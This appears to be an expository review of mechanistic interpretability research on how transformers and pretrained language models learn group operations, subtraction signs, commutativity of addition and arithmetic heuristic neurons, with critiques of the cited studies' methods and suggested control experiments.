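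In D3, for example, let b and c be the rotations other than the identity, and let f, g and h be the reflections, labelled so that f∘b = g and b∘f = h. For the question "fb=", the copying head attends to "bf=h" and raises the score of h. But f∘c is also h, so if "fc=h" is in the context, head 3.2 attends to it and lowers the score of h. Head 3.4 can likewise lower the score of h if "gb=h" is in the context.

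If this explanation is right, the network should make more mistakes when the context is short, because short contexts often lack the equations that rule out the copied answer. In a sequence from D5 alone, the chance that neither of these equations has appeared is about 82% after 10 random equations and 13% after 100. Accuracy on the test set for mirror images fits this pattern, rising from 89% with 10 equations to 95% with 25, 98% with 50 and 99% with 100, while accuracy on exact copying is 100% at every length.

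That is only indirect evidence, since short contexts make other things harder too. A direct test would be to remove heads 3.2 and 3.4 and count how often the network gives the mirrored answer to dihedral questions. If cancellation corrects these errors, removing the heads should make them common but hardly change accuracy on cyclic groups when the mirror image is in the context.

### The order in which the skills appear

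The network acquired its skills in a sequence that recurred across runs and network sizes:

1. It learned where the equals signs and commas go.
2. It learned which letters belong to the same group. At about the same time, it began to promote both operands, which gave it about 50% accuracy on identity questions.
3. It learned to copy exact equations and then mirror images, during a sharp drop in the training loss.
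4. It improved gradually on identity and cancellation questions together.
5. It began to solve some associativity questions.

Todd and colleagues suggest that identity and cancellation improve together because both require the model to lower the score of a wrong candidate. The model had already learned the mechanisms that raise scores, which are closure and the promotion of both operands.

The shortcut therefore appears before the mechanism that could correct it, so the network should have given many mirrored answers in dihedral groups for a while before it stopped. This remains a prediction, because the researchers report overall accuracy for each skill but not the kinds of errors. Commutativity needed the most data in Chang and colleagues' experiment, but their network had to recall a rearranged expression from its weights, whereas here attention only has to find the mirror image in the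 context.

Todd and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in how often a training sequence combined several groups. The network whose sequences each used one group was the slowest to generalize to withheld questions. Networks trained with more mixing generalized sooner and usually better, even though their training loss was higher. Equations repeat less often when a sequence combines several groups, so copying solves fewer questions.

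*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) replaced the activation that encodes a token's role in an example with the average activation for another role, and counted how often this flipped the network's answer. Some networks trained with 100 tokens generalized well but their answers rarely flipped, so they had apparently found a solution that did not depend on abstract roles. More varied training data and training far past convergence both made such roles more likely to emerge. Todd and colleagues compared only the loss and accuracy of their five networks, so mixing groups may have changed how quickly the mechanisms formed, which mechanisms formed, or both.

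### Transfer to other operations

There are five groups with eight elements, and the training data included two of them, C8 and D4. Todd and colleagues tested the network on the other three. Two are commutative, and the third, the quaternion group Q8, is not. The network was nearly perfect on all three, including on withheld questions. It can't have memorized their tables, so its mechanisms must apply to groups in general, or at least to small ones.

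The researchers also tried three structures that need not be groups. A semigroup has an associative operation but may lack an identity and inverses. In a quasigroup, the equations a∘x = b and x∘a = b each have exactly one solution for every a and b, but the operation need not be associative. A magma is any set with an operation, which need not obey any laws.

| Structure | Laws that must hold | Accuracy on withheld questions |
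|---|---|---|
| New groups of eight elements | Associativity, identity, inverses, cancellation | Nearly 100% |
| Semigroup | Associativity | High |
| Quasigroup | Cancellation | At most 50% |
| Magma | None | Near zero |

At first sight, this seems to contradict the results on the five test sets. Associativity was the network's weakest skill and it had mastered cancellation, yet it did well on a structure that guarantees only associativity and poorly on one that guarantees cancellation.

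The quasigroup result is the more informative of the two. *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (2026) explains that the table of a finite quasigroup is a Latin square, in which every element occurs exactly once in each row and column, so elimination remains valid. Todd and colleagues found that accuracy on quasigroup questions that cancellation could settle reached 100% at around 50 equations. They conclude that cancellation is a general mechanism that does not depend on the rest of the group structure.

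However, it does not explain why overall accuracy stays at or below 50%. In a quasigroup of eight elements, 200 random equations would be enough to answer about 99% of withheld questions by cancellation. If the quasigroup was about that size, the network failed on many questions that its own mechanism could answer. Context length may be part of the reason, since accuracy on cancellation in ordinary groups also fell, from 97% to 76%, as the number of equations rose from 50 to 200.

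The identity mechanism may also contribute to the network's errors on quasigroups. In a quasigroup, every element x has exactly one d with x∘d = x. In a group, this d is always the identity, but in a quasigroup without an identity it varies with x, so the context contains many equations that each look like evidence of an identity. In the steering experiments, inserting one such equation was enough to confuse the network. One test of this explanation would be to check whether its wrong answers on quasigroups tend to be one of the two operands.

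The meaning of the semigroup result depends on which semigroup is used. *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* states that an associative quasigroup is always a group, so cancellation must fail somewhere in any finite semigroup that is not a group. In multiplication mod 7 with zero included, cancellation fails only when an operand is zero, so the mechanisms learned on groups would still work for most questions. If every product in the semigroup is the same element, cancellation fails everywhere, and high accuracy would mean that the network can stop using elimination when the context contradicts it.

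The collapse on magmas is weak evidence about which laws the network relies on. If the table is random, the other equations contain no information about a withheld product, so no method can beat guessing. Any network that always answers with some element of an eight-element magma will be right 12.5% of the time on average, whether or not it applies cancellation. Accuracy well below 12.5% would mean the network often answers with letters from outside the magma.

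A better test would use operations that break particular laws but are still predictable, such as subtraction mod 5. Cancellation works for subtraction, but copying the answer from the mirror image always fails when the operands differ. Given "1 − 0 = 1", written in arbitrary letters, the identity rule would wrongly answer 0 − 1 with 1. The network's errors on subtraction would show which rules it applies outside groups, and whether cancellation can overrule copying and the identity rule.

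## Addition and subtraction in pretrained language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, which contains both addition and subtraction, so keeping track of operand order should help them predict it. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, tested both operations in eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models often answered as if 3 − 5 and 5 − 3 were both 2.

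### A missing minus sign

The eight models were only pretrained, so they had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each model was given numbers that it represents as single tokens, 0 to 9 for Qwen3 and Gemma-2 and 0 to 999 for Llama-3 and OLMo-2. In half of the subtraction problems, a was larger than b, and in the other half it was smaller.

Qwen3-8B scored almost 100% on addition but only about 57% on subtraction, and OLMo-2-32B scored over 99% and about 56%. Neither subtraction score is much above 50%, the most a network that ignores operand order could get on such a set. Nearly all the errors came from problems with a < b. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and the largest Llama were almost perfect when the answer was positive but scored below 5% when it was negative. Qwen3-8B's scores on these two halves average to about 52%, so its 57% overall may include problems with a = b.

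These are some of the results for a < b, in percent. "Size right" counts an answer as correct even if the minus sign is missing:

| Model | Correct, no examples | Size right, no examples | Correct, five examples | Size right, five examples | Correct, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2 | 49.1 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 99.9 |
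| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 100 |

Without solved examples in the prompt, a missing sign explains most errors only in the two OLMo-2 models. In the others, most wrong answers also had the wrong size. With five examples, all eight models got the size right in at least 87% of cases, but most still left out the sign. The examples may even have encouraged this if most of them had positive answers.

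The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The prompts printed in the paper's appendix put the word "difference" between the two numbers, and in everyday English the difference between 3 and 5 is 2. But the models failed in the same way on −b + a, which is a sum, so the wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Whether the models ignore order

Unlike a model that always outputs |a − b|, these models do not treat subtraction as commutative, at least when the prompt contains no examples. The single-digit test includes both orders of every pair, and Qwen3-8B answered nearly all the problems with a > b correctly. If it ignored order, it would give 3 − 5 the same answer as 5 − 3, so nearly all its answers for a < b would have the right magnitude, but only 37% did.

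Jobanputra and colleagues take the result for −b + a as evidence that the difficulty lies in producing negative answers, not in subtraction. The result does show that the problem isn't limited to the form a − b. But it doesn't rule out that the models ignore token order, because −5 + 3 and −3 + 5 consist of the same tokens, and a model that ignored their order would confuse them too.

The researchers got better evidence from linear probes, which they trained on the last layer of three of the models to predict whether the answer should be negative. The probes were at least 99.6% accurate for single-token numbers and at least 99.1% accurate for longer ones. A network that ignored the order of the numbers would produce identical activations for 3 − 5 and 5 − 3, so no probe could exceed 50% accuracy on such pairs. The last layer therefore contains information about order even when the model omits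 the minus sign from its output.

This doesn't prove that the models had worked out the sign, because a linear probe can calculate a − b itself if the activations contain the two operands along separate directions. Training the same probe on addition prompts would be a useful control, because addition doesn't require the sign of a − b. If the probe did equally well there, it would probably be calculating the sign from the operands. In related work, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could decode both the model's own full answer and the correct one from the activations, in addition and subtraction.

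*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) examined sign errors that five instruction-tuned open models made in longer calculations (matrix determinants and integrals). The models usually settled on a sign in the last quarter of their layers. Two late layers of Qwen-2.5-72B favoured the minus token regardless of which sign was correct, so they were not applying a rule about subtraction. A layer between them often counteracted this bias.

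In these tasks, wrong minus signs outnumbered wrong plus signs by 1,037 to 491. Language models therefore don't generally tend to leave out minus signs, and the omissions in the subtraction test probably depend on the context.

Agarwal and colleagues also changed the signs by intervening on the activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting a single direction corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in held-out integrals. The same method had almost no effect in Phi-4. A similar intervention along the direction found by the sign probes could test whether the models in the subtraction study can use the information that those probes read.

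### Instruction-tuned and current models

Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on requests and good responses, largely removed the problem. The tuned versions of all eight models scored at least 88% on problems with a < b, and four scored 100%. Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that the tuning data helped, since the data for OLMo-2 include subtractions with negative answers. But the tuned models could also write up to 500 tokens, versus 20 for the pretrained ones, so they had room to work through each subtraction before answering.

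The models that Agarwal and colleagues tested rarely made this mistake either. On 48 plain subtraction problems, 25 of them with negative answers, the five models gave 237 correct answers out of 240. Always answering |a − b| would have produced 115 correct answers.

All these models are small or old by current standards. Jobanputra and colleagues could not test closed models because their pretrained versions are not available. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested newer models on harder arithmetic without letting them write out steps. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right, compared with 33.2% for GPT-5.2. A model that can do this is very unlikely to get 3 − 5 wrong, so the missing minus sign is best seen as a weakness of small pretrained models.

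### Swapping the operands of a sum

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested whether language models treat addition as commutative, using 50,000 pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits. They counted a violation whenever a model got A + B right but B + A wrong. In the setting with the most violations, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B violated commutativity on 27% of pairs and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 15%. They conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying the rules of addition.

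Low accuracy alone could produce these figures. If a model gets a share p of sums right and its errors on the two orders are unrelated, it will get A + B right and B + A wrong in a share p(1 − p) of cases. The two models' overall accuracies were 43.3% and 83.0%, which gives 25% and 14%. The violations show that the order of the numbers sometimes affected the models' answers, but they are weak evidence about commutativity. A better test would compare mirrored sums (A + B and B + A) with other sums that have the same total, as Kvinge and colleagues did for their group networks.

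The study also replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols and told the models what each one stood for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. A general rule for addition should not depend on notation, but this task also requires translating every digit and the answer. On one part of the task, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to reason at length scored 43%, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary version, so much of the difficulty may lie in translating and adding without intermediate steps. Commutativity violations were rare with the new symbols, but only because a violation requires one correct answer and the models gave very few.

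In a smaller test on long numbers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 83% on addition and 44% on subtraction. If half of the subtraction problems had negative answers, missing minus signs could explain most of the gap, but Yan and colleagues do not report the results by sign.

In the 2025 workshop paper *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues looked for commutativity in language models' activations, using the cosine-similarity test described earlier. Their broader search for mathematical structure gave mixed results. The models stored a lot of information, such as which numbers divide the operands of a multiplication, but the structures were often local and not robust.

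As in the group networks, high similarity between mirrored sums would mean little without a non-commutative control. Subtraction is the natural choice, but "37 − 25 =" and "25 − 37 =" have different answers, which would also make their vectors less similar.

Only a narrow range of layers could show that Llama3-8B treats mirrored sums alike before it has computed the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the model copies the second operand to the equals sign mainly in layer 15 and the first operand in layer 16, and that probes can read the answer there from layer 16 on. Vectors at the equals sign should therefore be similar for almost any operands before layer 15 and, soon afterwards, for any two sums with the same answer.

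### Arithmetic from many narrow heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether language models use a general algorithm for arithmetic or memorize answers. They gave Llama3-8B and three other models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find which parts of each model affected the answer. Attention heads bring the operands and the operator to the equals sign. Feed-forward neurons in the later layers then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to do this.

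Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, or when the digits fit a template. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, but no single neuron identifies it as the answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

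They could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. They then switched off all the neurons of one type and tested the model on prompts that fit the pattern. Accuracy on these prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 neurons per layer that best matched each prompt reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training they examined. The heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism, so their development did not resemble the late jump in grokking.

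A collection of heuristics can produce commutative addition without a rule for commutativity. A neuron that responds to sums between 150 and 180 responds the same way to 100 + 60 and 60 + 100. But a neuron that responds when the first operand is even will respond to 100 + 61 and not to 61 + 100. The scores of candidate answers stay the same after a swap only if other neurons respond to the second operand in the same way. If they match imperfectly, a swap could change the answer when two candidates have similar scores.

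Nikankin and colleagues already have the data to check how well the heuristics respect commutativity. They plot each neuron's activation on a grid with one operand on each axis, so the grid is symmetric if swapping the operands leaves the activation unchanged. For addition, one could count the neurons with symmetric grids and check whether the others have partners with mirror-image grids.

Their subtraction data leave out the most informative cases, problems with negative answers, because the models write these answers with more than one token. On the remaining problems, a network that always outputs |a − b| would be perfectly accurate, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the order of the operands. The attention heads are better evidence, since separate heads copy the first and second operands, which lets later layers tell them apart.

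Only some of the important neurons are specific to one operator. Nikankin and colleagues say that about 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it. In their appendix, however, they report that the neurons shared by two operators make up on average 54% of the two sets combined. Since the sets are equally large, two operators share on average about 70% of their important neurons. Many neurons must therefore serve operators that obey different laws.

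### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

A model that used separate heuristics for each way of writing a sum would be unlikely to have a general law of addition. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared symbolic arithmetic, word problems and Python code in three pretrained Llama-3 models. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and selected those that ranked highly in all three. In the later layers, these shared neurons were enough to recover nearly all of the models' performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them greatly reduced that performance.

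They also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The same neurons therefore control the output in each format, but the models may not compute the answer in the same way. The late layers of the successful run already contain the right answer, so the copied activations may simply transfer it.

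The neurons' patterns were also similar across formats. In Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the shared addition neurons that matched some pattern had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For subtraction, the figure was 23.5%, compared with about 1% by chance. Subtraction also reuses neurons across formats, but fewer of them have exactly the same roles in each.

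Most of the neuron labels for addition concern the result rather than the operands, including 1,813 of the 2,304 labels (79%) in symbolic addition. A neuron can have several labels. Neurons that respond only to the sum would react the same way to a + b and b + a, so these models' commutativity may come mostly from computing the sum, with no separate rule for swapping operands. However, the method may overstate the share of result labels because, when looking for patterns in the result, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the neuron's effect on the correct answer, and that effect depends only on the result.

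*Arithmetic in the Wild* (ICML 2026) describes a more unified mechanism, which Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition in several tasks. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. According to *a geometric calculator*, an account of this work by the interpretability company Goodfire, individual neurons behave very similarly across four tasks, and changing the computed sum changes the month the model names.

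A neuron may look like an isolated heuristic when studied alone and still be part of a calculation that works for many inputs. Some of the neurons that Goodfire describes handle remainders on division by 2 and others handle remainders on division by 5, much like the heuristics that respond to remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* likewise proposes that language models add with a version of the clock algorithm.

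None of these studies tests the laws directly. One could test commutativity by asking Llama for the month six months after August and the month eight months after June. Both questions lead to the sum 14, but 6 and 8 swap order and roles, since each is the starting month in one question and the number of months added in the other. If the activations became the same as soon as the model had computed the sum, the addition mechanism would be commutative even when the numbers swap roles.

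### Learning digits from patterns of symbols

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that models learn arithmetic as a set of mappings between symbols, starting with the simplest. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%.

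The last digit is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the operands. In 27 × 38, the 7 and the 8 determine that the answer ends in 6. Deng and colleagues call such a mapping from a few input digits to one output digit a "subgroup", a term unrelated to subgroups in algebra. Middle digits depend on many input digits and on carries, and the models learned them last.

A model that learns this way could follow commutativity for one digit of the answer and not for another. There are only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, so it can learn separately that 7 + 8 ends in 5 and that 8 + 7 ends in 5. Testing only the last digit would therefore give little evidence about whether the model has learned a general law. The middle digits would be more informative, because a model can't learn all the relevant combinations one by one.

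The same researchers also trained the models on altered operations, such as a + b + 15 and a × b × 2. Accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of ordinary addition and 3.7 points of ordinary multiplication. They explain this by the entropy of the answer's digits, a measure of how varied they are. The alterations did not change the overall variety of answers. Operations with fewer possible answers, such as addition mod 10, were easier to learn.

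These experiments can't show whether commutativity or associativity helps the models, because all the altered operations that only add a constant or multiply by one keep both laws. For example, combining three numbers with a + b + 15 gives a + b + c + 30 wherever the brackets go. Only the identity changes, so 0 no longer leaves other numbers unchanged. The similar accuracy therefore suggests at most that the usual role of 0 made little difference.

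A small change to the experiment would test the effect of commutativity. The operands in the addition task run from 10 to 99, so a − b + 109 produces the same answers as a + b with the same frequencies, and therefore the same entropy. But swapping the operands changes the answer. If the models learned this operation more slowly than a + b + 15, which is also unfamiliar but commutative, entropy could not explain the difference.
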